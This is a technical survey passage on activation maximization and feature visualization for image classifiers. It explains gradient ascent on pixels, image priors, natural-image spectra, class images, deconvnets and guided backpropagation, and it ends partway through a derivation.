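# Activation maximization and the development of feature visualization for convolutional networks

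## Units, gradients and the search for a preferred image

Activation maximization is a technique for finding out what a part of a trained neural network responds to. It starts from an arbitrary image, often random noise, and changes the pixels in small steps to increase that part's output. The final image should show what the part detects. Feature visualization is a looser term for making such images, and here it means activation maximization combined with a method for keeping the images natural-looking.

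The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to neuroscience experiments in the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex. One cell fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call such a picture the cell's preferred stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel had to find it by trying one picture after another, whereas someone studying an artificial network knows every connection strength and can calculate which change to the picture would raise the response. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues formulated the search this way in 2009, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the same basic loop.

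### What a convolutional network computes

A digital colour image has three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), so an image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 numbers. A convolutional network transforms these numbers layer by layer, and a network that classifies images ends with one score for each category.

Most of the network's computation consists of applying filters, which are small grids of weights. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large when the patch resembles the pattern of the weights, so a filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives a large sum wherever a bright area meets a dark one to its right. The network slides the same filter across the whole image. Each position yields one number, the output of one neuron,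 and all the neurons that share a filter form a channel. The stride is the distance the filter moves between positions. With a stride of 2, the grid of outputs is half as wide and half as high as the grid of inputs.

Two simpler operations come between the filters. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, *x*), which replaces every negative number with zero. Pooling summarizes a small neighbourhood by a single number, the largest value in max pooling or the mean in average pooling. Because strides and pooling shrink the grid, a neuron deep in the network draws on a much larger region of the picture than one near the input.

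The last layer produces a raw score for each class, the logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits $S_1, S_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Two networks recur throughout the literature. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced the first, which soon became known as AlexNet. It has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Its first layer applies 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, with a stride of 4, and the whole network has 60 million adjustable parameters. CaffeNet, which appears in many visualization papers, is a close variant. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the second, GoogLeNet, which has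 22 layers and a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet. It consists mostly of "Inception modules", which apply filters of several sizes in parallel and stack the results. Later versions were named Inception-V2, V3 and V4 (*Applications of Artificial Neural Networks in Microorganism Image Analysis*, 2021), so the original is also called InceptionV1.

Both groups trained their networks on ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million labelled photographs from the web. The yearly competition that made both networks famous used about 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 classes. AlexNet won in 2012. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses on 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

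The "unit" in a visualization can be a single neuron, a whole channel or a class output, and its activation is the number it gives for a particular image. GoogLeNet has many possible units. Its first layer has 64 channels on a grid of 112 × 112 positions, or about 800,000 neurons. Midway through the network, the grid is 14 × 14 and there are 512 or more channels. After the last pooling step, 1,024 numbers remain, and the network computes its 1,000 class logits from them.

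### The gradient and the loop

If one pixel value in an image rises very slightly, the activation of a given unit may rise, fall or stay the same. The derivative of the activation with respect to that pixel value measures the rate of change. The gradient is the collection of these derivatives for all pixel values. For AlexNet, it consists of 150,528 numbers, which can be laid out as an image the same size as the input.

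Backpropagation computes the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to every pixel in one backward pass. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the rule for each kind of layer. A convolution passes the gradient back through the same filter, flipped. A ReLU passes it back only where its input was positive. Max pooling sends it only to the position that held the largest value.

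Activation maximization repeats this calculation many times. The researcher chooses a starting image $x_0$, computes the unit's activation $a(x_0)$ and its gradient, adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, and starts again from the result:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The step size $\epsilon$ is chosen by trial and error. The loop ends when the activation reaches a threshold or after a set number of steps. Training a network also uses gradients, but it adjusts the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed at their trained values and only the image changes.

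The researcher also has to decide what $a$ stands for. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists the usual options: one neuron at one position, a channel across all positions, an entire layer, a class logit or a class probability. Most of the paper's own images use a channel.

The choice between logit and probability matters because a class's probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. With three classes that each have a logit of 2, each has a probability of one third. If the other two logits drop to −2, the first class's probability rises to about 96%, although its own logit has not changed and the image may contain no more evidence for it than before. Simonyan and colleagues maximized logits for this reason, and they found the images from probabilities less distinct. Olah and colleagues also got better-looking images from logits but were less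 sure why, since it may simply be harder to optimize through the softmax. However, a search that raises the logit for "hartebeest" will probably also raise the logit for "impala", a similar antelope, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that the resulting image may then miss whatever is distinctive about the target. Maximizing the probability favors features that distinguish the target from similar classes.

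### The linear case

In one situation the best image follows from a short calculation. Imagine an image with only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a unit with weights (3, 4) and no ReLU:

$$a(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$$

The gradient is (3, 4) for every image, so the loop would keep adding multiples of (3, 4) forever, and the activation would grow without limit. To get an answer, we have to limit the size of the image, which is usually measured by the norm $\|x\|$, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) includes such a limit in its definition of a visualization by allowing only inputs of norm 1.

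Suppose a linear unit has weights (3, 4) and the norm of the image is fixed at 10. The image (10, 0) gives an activation of 30, and (0, 10) gives 40. The image (6, 8) gives 18 + 32 = 50, the maximum for that norm. The activation equals the norm of the weights times the norm of the image times the cosine of the angle between them, here 5 × 10 × cos θ. It is largest when the two vectors point the same way, as they do here because (6, 8) is twice (3, 4). The preferred image of a linear unit is therefore its own filter, scaled to the allowed norm.

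A penalty can do the work of the hard limit. Simonyan and colleagues subtract a multiple of the squared norm from the score. In the two-pixel example, with a multiple of one quarter, the quantity to maximize becomes

$$3x_1 + 4x_2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$$

and its peak lies at (6, 8) again. From a blank image (0, 0) and with a step size of 1, the loop goes to (3, 4), then (4.5, 6), then (5.25, 7), and halves the remaining distance at every step.

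This is a small instance of the general problem. Nguyen and colleagues write it as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, \bigl( a(x) - R(x) \bigr)$$

where $x^*$ is the image sought and $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less acceptable. $R$ stands for the image prior, the researcher's advance assumption about what images should look like. Each step of the loop now climbs the gradient of $a$ and descends the gradient of $R$. Some priors have no convenient formula to differentiate, and for these the researcher alters the image directly at every step instead, for example by blurring it slightly.

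### Why deeper units have no such formula

Near the input, the maximizing images are nearly identical to the filters when a suitable prior is used, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). This comparison works only for filters that act directly on pixels. A filter in the tenth layer has weights on the channels of the ninth, and those weights can't be viewed as a picture.

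With a second layer, a unit can have more than one preferred image, which is a deeper obstacle than display. Suppose one unit computes max(0, 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂), another computes max(0, −3*x*₁ − 4*x*₂), and a third adds their outputs. In a real network, the third unit would resemble a detector that responds to an edge regardless of which side is brighter. Among images of norm 10, it has two best images, (6, 8) and (−6, −8), each with an activation of 50. Adding the two filters gives (0, 0), and averaging the two best images gives a blank image that does not activate the unit. A search will end at one of the two best images, depending on where it began, and its result will not show that the other exists.

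A large network can contain millions of ReLUs. As long as the same ReLUs stay open and the same positions win in each max-pooling step, a network of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling acts as a single linear filter, and the gradient equals that filter. But any change to the image can open some ReLUs and close others, which changes the filter. The gradient is therefore reliable only for a short step, and the computer must recalculate it for the next one. Because the problem is non-convex, gradient ascent finds a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve but that may not be the best overall.

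Sources differ on how much the starting image matters in practice. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the results as heavily dependent on it, while Nguyen and colleagues report that searches from different random images often produce similar results. Both may be right, because samples of random noise are statistically alike, whereas a photograph is a very different starting point.

### Natural images and spatial frequency

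Limiting the norm keeps the values finite but does little to make the image recognizable. Ruderman (1994), a study of the statistics of natural scenes, treats each greyscale image of 256 × 256 pixels as a point in a space of 65,536 dimensions. Natural images fill a vanishingly small part of that space. Maximizing the activation alone does not steer the search toward that part, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the usual result as fine-grained noise that strongly excites the unit but that people can't recognize as anything, similar to an adversarial example (an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it).

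Spatial frequency is the most useful way to describe what is wrong with such images. It measures how rapidly brightness changes across an image. The Fourier transform expresses any image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions, and the squared amplitude of each wave is its power, or energy. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) gives the example of tree trunks, which are large structures that contribute at low frequencies, and leaves, which are details that contribute at high ones. At the highest frequencies, brightness alternates from one pixel to the next, as on a fine checkerboard.

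Photographs of the world share a characteristic spectrum. Power falls steeply as frequency $f$ rises, roughly as

$$P(f) \propto \frac{1}{f^{\alpha}}$$

with $\alpha$ typically around 2, according to *NFIG* (2025), a paper on image generation. Doubling the frequency thus cuts the power to about a quarter. In a 256 × 256 image that obeyed the law exactly, little more than 1% of the waves, those of lowest frequency, would carry over half of the energy, even leaving out the average brightness. Random noise, by contrast, has on average the same power at every frequency.

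Television engineers noticed the regularity in the 1950s, as *On Advances in Statistical Modeling of Natural Images* recounts, and vision researchers established it for natural scenes in the late 1980s. It is also robust. When Ruderman reduced greyscale photographs to pure black and white, which destroys most of the shading, the exponent changed by only about 0.01.

This is convenient for designing an image prior, because a penalty on high frequencies requires no knowledge of dogs, cars or faces. But matching the spectrum is a weak requirement. Noise reshaped to follow the same law looks like clouds, so an image can have the right distribution of energy across frequencies without depicting anything.

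### General and particular questions

Researchers also use the gradient of an activation to investigate which pixels in a given photograph account for the unit's response. Olah and colleagues call this attribution and distinguish it from feature visualization, though they warn that others have used the terms loosely, sometimes calling attribution "feature visualization".

Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient of a class score in two ways in the same paper. To find which pixels mattered in a particular photograph, they computed the gradient once, at that photograph. Close to the photograph, the network behaves approximately like a linear unit with the gradient as its weights, so a large entry marks a pixel where a small change would affect the score strongly. They took the largest absolute value among the three colours at each pixel and displayed the result as a "saliency map", in which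 the object tends to stand out. To find an image that represented the class in general, they started from a blank image and followed the gradient step by step.

Saliency maps and synthesized images provide different information about a unit. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, a saliency map may show that the bird's pixels mattered in that picture and the branch's did not. It doesn't show whether the unit would respond as strongly to a bird in flight, to feathers without a bird, or to something that has never been photographed. A synthesized image can provide evidence about those possibilities, but it doesn't explain why the unit responded to that particular photograph.

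## First demonstrations by image synthesis, 2009 to 2013

Computational neuroscientists were calculating preferred images before deep learning researchers did. In *Applying Slow Feature Analysis to Image Sequences Yields a Rich Repertoire*, Berkes and Wiskott (2002) trained a model of the visual cortex on 16 × 16 pixel patches of natural photographs. For each unit, they then found the image that maximized its output among all images whose norm equaled the average norm of the training patches, so that the result would be comparable to a typical input. Most of the images showed a small group of parallel stripes, a pattern to which many cells in the visual cortex also respond most strongly.

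Berkes and Wiskott warned that such an image gives only a first hint of how a unit behaves, so they also looked for changes to the image that had little effect on the unit's response. Sliding the stripes sideways, for example, never reduced the response by more than 20%, so the units responded to an edge largely regardless of its exact position.

These units were fairly simple, each computing a quadratic polynomial in the pixel values. Seven years later, *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) applied the same kind of search to units several layers deep and named it activation maximization.

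### Hidden units in small networks

Erhan and colleagues wanted to compare what different kinds of deep network had learned. Researchers had only worked out in 2006 how to train densely connected networks of many layers efficiently. They could already display the first layer's filters as pictures, but they had few ways to examine the higher layers.

The report covers two kinds of network, neither of them convolutional. A Deep Belief Net is a stack of layers in which each layer learns to model the outputs of the layer below. It is a generative model, meaning it can also run from the top layer down to produce new images. A stacked denoising autoencoder also learns one layer at a time, but each layer is trained to reconstruct a clean input from a corrupted copy. Both kinds learn without labels. Erhan and colleagues trained them on 2.5 million distorted versions of the handwritten digits in the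 MNIST dataset, at 28 × 28 pixels, and on 100,000 patches of natural images, at 12 × 12 pixels.

They defined the preferred image of unit $i$ in layer $j$ as

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the unit's activation, $\theta$ stands for the network's fixed weights and $\rho$ is the average norm of the images in the dataset. The activation here is the weighted sum that enters the unit, before the unit's own nonlinearity. The search began with random pixel values between 0 and 1. After every gradient step, the program rescaled the whole image to norm $\rho$, and it stopped when the activation had almost ceased to rise. Individual pixels could leave the range from 0 to 1. Keeping them inside it made the digit results worse, and Erhan and colleagues argued that the constraint was unnecessary anyway, because they were looking for something like a filter and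 not for a valid picture.

The norm constraint was the only image prior, but the results for the third layer still looked structured. Some units trained on digits produced shapes resembling digits, and some trained on natural patches produced corners. In the second layer of the Deep Belief Net, many images were gratings of parallel stripes.

Erhan and colleagues were more surprised by how little the starting point mattered. For each unit, they ran the search from nine random images and kept the result with the highest activation, but most runs reached roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. A third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of the pixels, so one would expect the runs to get stuck in different places. The researchers wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or each unit in these networks really had one dominant pattern that activated it.

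A preferred pattern is less informative if it also excites every other unit in the layer. To test for this, they fed each unit's pattern back into the network and recorded the other units' activations as well. After correcting for units that respond to many patterns, they found that each pattern mostly activated the unit it had been made for. This is a better check than looking at the patterns, since it could have failed even if every pattern had looked convincing.

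### Two other ways to picture a unit

The same report compares activation maximization with two alternatives. The first works only for networks that can generate images, such as the Deep Belief Net. The researcher fixes, or "clamps", one unit in the "on" state, and the rest of the network produces images consistent with it. The program alternately samples the top two layers, each given the current state of the other, and passes the result down to the pixels every 100 rounds. The researcher can view the samples individually or average them.

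Samples generated with one unit clamped looked like complete digits or patches, and the average for a digit unit looked like one digit or two superimposed. Activation maximization produced something more like parts of images. Erhan and colleagues thought the parts might represent a single unit more accurately, because many other units also contribute to a sampled digit. They also showed with Bayes' rule that if nearly all the samples for a clamped unit were the same image, activation maximization would find that image too.

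The second alternative, which Honglak Lee and colleagues had published in 2008, needs no search at all. To picture a unit in the second layer, one adds up the first-layer filters, each multiplied by the strength of its connection to the unit, and usually keeps only the strongest connections. This ignores the nonlinearity between the layers. Its connection with the gradient is easy to see for a unit whose activation is

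$$h(x) = \sum_k v_k \, \sigma(w_k \cdot x)$$

where $w_k$ are the first-layer filters, $v_k$ the connection strengths and $\sigma$ the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x} = \sum_k v_k \, \sigma'(w_k \cdot x) \, w_k$$

When all the first-layer units are near the middle of the sigmoid, their slopes $\sigma'$ are all close to ¼, and the gradient points in nearly the same direction as Lee's weighted sum. When some units are near 0 or 1, their slopes are close to zero and their filters contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Lee's weighted sum approximates one gradient step taken where the slopes are nearly equal, while activation maximization recalculates the slopes as the image changes. On the digits, the weighted sum recovered only parts of the patterns that activation maximization found, and less sharply. Erhan and colleagues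 therefore preferred activation maximization, but noted that they had no objective measure for comparing the three methods.

They also reported failures on natural patches of 20 × 20 pixels, where the search no longer settled on a single pattern and the clamped samples varied so much that their average was meaningless. They reasoned that digits and tiny patches are simple images, and that a unit trained on more complex images may have no single simple description. The number of pixels alone can't explain the failure, because a digit image has 784 pixels and a 20 × 20 patch has only 400. They still thought convolutional networks might make good visualizations possible for larger images.

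### A face unit learned without labels

The next well-known example came from a far larger network, though still not a convolutional one. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a network could develop a face detector without being told which images contained faces. They trained a nine-layer autoencoder with a billion connections on 200 × 200 pixel frames, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. As in a convolutional network, each unit received input from only a small region of the layer below, but units at different positions did not share weights.

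Nothing in such a network indicates which unit, if any, responds to faces, so Le and colleagues had to search for one. They assembled 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest other objects. For every neuron, they tried 20 activation thresholds and recorded how accurately each separated faces from everything else. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face".

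Choosing the best of many neurons on the same images used to score them inflates the top score somewhat. But the best neuron in a copy of the network with random, untrained weights scored only 67.0%, so selection explains little of the result. The best of 100,000 simple linear filters scored 74%. When Le and colleagues removed the training images in which a standard face detector had found a face and retrained the network, the best neuron's score fell to 72.5%.

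They then used two methods to find the neuron's preferred image. They collected the 48 test images that activated the neuron most, and they computed the input of norm 1 that maximized its output, returning the input to norm 1 after each gradient step. They regarded the methods as complementary, because the top test images may be partly accidental and the optimization may stop at a local maximum. Both methods indicated that the neuron preferred faces. The same procedure yielded a cat-face neuron and a human-body neuron, with accuracies of about 75% and 77%. The best linear filter reached about 68% for each.

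The synthesized face was a small part of the evidence. Le and colleagues had already chosen the neuron because it responded to faces in the test images, and the synthesized face confirmed that result. It could not show that the neuron was wrong on nearly a fifth of those images. Le and colleagues also shifted, enlarged and rotated ten face images and found that the neuron kept responding, which a single optimal image could not have shown.

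### Class images from an ImageNet network

The last layer of a network trained with labels has one output per class, so researchers don't have to search for the relevant unit. Simonyan and colleagues used these outputs in 2013 and were, to their knowledge, the first to apply activation maximization to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Their network resembled AlexNet but was narrower. It missed the correct label in its top five guesses on 17.7% of the validation images, compared with 18.2% for a single AlexNet.

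For a class $c$, they looked for the image

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

where $S_c$ is the class logit and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on the squared norm, known as an L2 penalty. Erhan's version fixed the norm in advance. Here the image can grow as long as the gain in the logit outweighs the penalty.

The search started from an image of all zeros, which represented the average training image because Simonyan and colleagues had subtracted that average from every photograph before training. The penalty therefore pulled every pixel toward its average value and left strong colours and edges only where they raised the logit enough to outweigh the penalty. The researchers added the average back before displaying the result. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes images made with this type of penalty as mostly grey and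 often unnatural, with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places.

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) interpreted the penalty as equivalent to assuming that images follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the average image. Under that assumption, each pixel varies independently of its neighbours, so a smooth patch and a speckled one with the same norm are equally plausible. Several later penalties favoured smooth images.

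Several of the resulting class images were nonetheless recognizable, and a single image often combined different aspects of a class. Nguyen and colleagues point out a weakness of such images in their survey. An image for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of pepper but no whole one, and the image alone doesn't show why. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin, which would be enough to identify most peppers. Or it may have learned the whole shape, and the search failed to assemble it because adding another piece of skin is an easy way to raise the logit.

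Simonyan and colleagues also compared their use of gradients with the deconvnet, a method for tracing a response back to a particular photograph.

### Logits or probabilities

Simonyan and colleagues got poorer images when they maximized class probabilities rather than logits, which they attributed to the search lowering the logits of other classes. In 2017, Olah and colleagues suggested that the softmax might instead be hard to optimize through.

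The gradient of the probability contains both possible causes:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x} \right)$$

Simonyan and colleagues objected to the subtracted sum because it rewards changes that lower other logits. The factor $P_c$ in front also makes optimization difficult. If a network with 1,000 classes initially assigns them roughly equal probabilities, $P_c$ is about 0.001, and the gradient is a thousandth of the size of the bracket. A penalty on the norm makes this worse, because a value of $\lambda$ that works when maximizing the logit can then overwhelm the class term and keep the image near zero.

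Maximizing the logarithm of the probability removes the factor and keeps the bracket:

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}$$

Using the logarithm can help tell these explanations apart, because it should produce good images if the small factor was the problem but should not help if the other classes were.

Reports conflict on whether maximizing the logarithm of the probability works better than maximizing the probability itself. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2016 that the logarithm worked well and recommended it. *DAM* (Tan, 2024) also used it, for networks that classify three-dimensional shapes, and reported a significant improvement. Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent trick and found it no better than the raw probability. They generally used the Adam optimizer, which adjusts its step size and should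 already compensate for much of a small factor in the gradient. Since logits still gave them better-looking images, their experience favours Simonyan's explanation, although they published no measurements.

The image prior may explain the difference. Both Nguyen's method and Tan's included a learned model of realistic images or shapes, which probably blocks most of the unnatural ways to lower the other classes' scores. Olah and colleagues also thought a strong learned prior fixes the problem, whatever its cause. With only a weak prior, the logit is the safer choice, and it remains common. For example, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* uses it on three newer networks, for essentially the reason Simonyan gave.

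Logits also have a drawback, because two networks can give the same probabilities for every image and still have different class images. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a network's first logit is the two-pixel linear unit from earlier, $3x_1 + 4x_2$, whose best image of norm 10 is (6, 8). Adding $5x_1$ to every logit doesn't change how the network classifies any image, but the first logit becomes $8x_1 + 4x_2$, and its best image of norm 10 is about (8.9, 4.5).

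Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that the logits of ordinary networks produce recognizable pictures because training happens to make a class's logit behave like a measure of how typical an image is of that class. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Adding a training term that strengthened this tendency made the gradients more structured and explanatory, and weakening the tendency had the opposite effect. On this view, Simonyan's images show the network's implicit model of what is typical of a class, which may differ from the features it uses to tell classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that such images may be of limited use for explaining a classifier's decisions.

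### What inspection by eye can establish

A recognizable image is evidence about the network, especially in these early experiments. Neither a limit on the norm nor a random or blank starting image contains any information about digits, faces or peppers, so if a face appears, its structure must have come from the weights. The activation is also measured, so the image proves that at least one input of this kind excites the unit.

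It is much harder to draw conclusions from a picture that looks bad than from one that looks good. The first-layer filters of Erhan and colleagues' Deep Belief Net looked unpromising for natural images, and they might have dismissed the network as a poor model on that basis. But the units in its second and third layers had clear preferred patterns.

A good-looking image can also mislead, because its structure need not come from training. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, a Stanford web page about networks trained without labels, compares trained units with units whose weights are random. Some of the random units also had striped gratings as their optimal images, and someone who saw only those images could have mistaken the units for learned edge detectors. The trained and random units differed in which changes to the grating they tolerated, which were recognizable types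 of change for the trained units and usually a jumble for the random ones.

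## Tracing a response back to the pixels of a photograph

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) picked photographs that strongly activated a unit and worked backward through the network to the pixels that caused the response. Their paper appeared a month before the one by Simonyan and colleagues, whose class images are made without a starting photograph.

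Zeiler and Fergus objected that activation maximization requires a careful choice of starting image and gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to an image that leave the unit's response intact. They proposed using a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, instead. Zeiler and others had used deconvnets in 2011 to learn features without labels, but the deconvnet in the 2013 paper ran the filters of an already trained network in reverse, with no learning of its own.

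### From one activation to the pixels

The program runs a photograph through the network and stores the activations. In the layer under study, it keeps one activation and sets the others to zero. It then passes that activation back through the network toward the image by repeating three operations.

The first operation, unpooling, approximately reverses max pooling. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so it can't be reversed exactly, but the program records the position of each maximum during the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. If a neighbourhood of four neurons held the values 1, 7, 3 and 2, the switch records the second position. When a value of 4 later arrives from the layer above, unpooling writes (0, 4, 0, 0).

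Next, the program replaces negative values with zero, as a ReLU does. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that activations in the forward pass are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't be either.

The last step is filtering. In the forward pass, a filter combines a patch of numbers into one. The transposed filter spreads one number back over the patch in proportion to the weights, so a value of 4 and a filter with weights (2, −1) give (8, −4) in the layer below. Where patches overlap, the contributions are added. This amounts to convolving with the same filter, flipped vertically and horizontally.

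When the program reaches the pixels, the result resembles a small piece of the original photograph, with its parts weighted by how much they contributed to the chosen activation. Zeiler and Fergus stressed that these projections are "not samples from the model", because the network generates nothing.

### What each layer responded to

Zeiler and Fergus applied the deconvnet to a network much like AlexNet. They took a random selection of channels in layers 2 to 5, found each channel's nine highest activations across the ImageNet validation photographs, and displayed each projection beside the patch it came from.

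Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to printed text. The channels in layer 4 were more class-specific, with one for dogs' faces and another for birds' legs. Layer 5 had channels for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

The nine patches that strongly activated one layer-5 channel seemed to have little in common, but their deconvnet projections showed the grass in the background of each photograph and none of the objects in front of it. Someone looking only at the patches would have had to guess that the channel was responding to the grass.

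Zeiler and Fergus also made projections at intervals during training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, while the upper layers took 40 to 50.

### A better first layer for AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus also used the projections to revise AlexNet's design. Its first-layer filters covered very high and very low spatial frequencies but few in between. The second-layer projections contained aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling fine detail too sparsely, which they attributed to the first layer's large stride. They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2.

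Their exact copy of AlexNet missed the correct label in its top five guesses on 18.1% of the validation images, and the modified network missed it on 16.5%. Five modified networks combined had an error of 15.3% on the test set, compared with 16.4% for five AlexNets. Adding a sixth network with wider middle layers lowered the error to 14.8%, the best published result on that dataset at the time.

It is less clear how much the deconvnet contributed to this. First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so they can be displayed without a deconvnet, and only seeing the aliasing in layer 2 required one. Zeiler and Fergus also restored the many connections in layers 3 to 5 that Krizhevsky and colleagues had left out when they split AlexNet across two graphics processors, but did not report how much each change contributed.

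### Covering parts of the photograph

To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and, at each position, recorded the total activity of the strongest layer-5 channel and the probability of the correct class.

In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest channel's projection showed the dog's face. Covering the face reduced the channel's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest channel responded to the lettering on the side, but the classification depended most on the wheel. In a third picture, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, while the classification depended on the dog. So a channel can respond strongly to something that has little effect on the classification.

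Activity fell whenever the square covered the region shown in the projection. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the projection "genuinely corresponds" to what stimulates the channel, and they took this as support for their other projections too. The test confirms the location, but it can't confirm that the particular lines and textures in a projection were the ones that mattered, because a plain crop of the same region would also have passed.

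### Three rules for the ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues then showed that the deconvnet computes almost the same thing as the gradient. Its flipped filters and switches match how backpropagation handles convolutions and max pooling, so the methods differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation zeroes the signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass, whereas the deconvnet zeroes it wherever the backward signal itself is negative. Researchers can therefore trace back a response in any layer, including the fully connected ones, by computing a gradient.

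In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two conditions in guided backpropagation, which passes a signal only where the forward value and the backward signal are both positive.

Suppose three neurons had forward values of (2, −1, 3) and the signals arriving from above are (−4, 5, 6):

| Method | Passes the signal where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | the forward value is positive | (−4, 0, 6) |
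| Deconvnet | the backward signal is positive | (0, 5, 6) |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | (0, 0, 6) |

The −4 means that making the first neuron slightly more active would lower the response under study. Backpropagation keeps this information, which the other two methods discard. The second neuron was inactive in this photograph, so a small change to its input would have no effect, yet the deconvnet still passes its signal of 5. Only backpropagation gives a true gradient. Springenberg and colleagues call the other two methods' results "imputed" versions of it.

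Guided backpropagation produced the cleanest pictures of the three and became popular. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) groups all three as "deconvolutional methods", which differ mainly in how they send signals back through ReLUs and convolutions.

### Where the natural look comes from

None of these methods uses an image prior, but their pictures contain clean outlines of eyes, fur and wheels. That structure comes from the photograph, which determines the max-pooling switches and, in backpropagation and guided backpropagation, also which ReLUs are active.

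Springenberg and colleagues had built a network that shrinks its grids with strides instead of max pooling, so they could test the deconvnet without switches. For the network's first three layers, the deconvnet produced clear patterns without any photograph. For higher layers, it failed to produce sharp, recognizable structure. They explained that higher units respond to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent what activates them.

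The two-pixel unit that adds max(0, 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂) and max(0, −3*x*₁ − 4*x*₂) illustrates the problem. Both backward signals are positive, so the deconvnet adds both filters and gets (3, 4) + (−3, −4) = (0, 0) for every input. Guided backpropagation uses the input to choose between the filters. It gives (3, 4) for the input (6, 8) and (−3, −4) for the input (−6, −8), in each case a scaled copy of the input.

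Springenberg and colleagues also replaced the strides in the trained network with max pooling, which made switches available. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, but the deconvnet failed completely without them. Because the max pooling was added only after training, this comparison may have been unfair to the deconvnet. In a version of AlexNet trained with max pooling, guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet.

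Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) worked out the extent of this copying in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They had noticed that in VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer network, the pictures from the deconvnet and guided backpropagation hardly changed when they traced back a different class. Ordinary saliency maps were noisy but changed a great deal.

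They analysed a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer, all with random weights. A small example shows why guided backpropagation recovers the input. An image patch has two pixels, with values (0, 2), and feeds eight neurons, two for each of the filters (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). In each pair, one neuron has a weight of +1 for some class and the other −1.

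Only the filters (1, 1) and (−1, 1) respond to the patch. Guided backpropagation keeps the neurons that responded and have positive weights, and adds their filters to get (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2), which is the patch itself. If every weight changes sign, as it might for a different class, the result is still (0, 2). Backpropagation also includes the negative weights, so its total is (0, 0). The deconvnet's total is also (0, 0), because it includes filters that did not respond to the patch.

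With random filters, the same thing happens on average. If the entries of a filter $w$ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, and $y$ is an image patch, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,w \cdot \mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\,\bigr] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \, \frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

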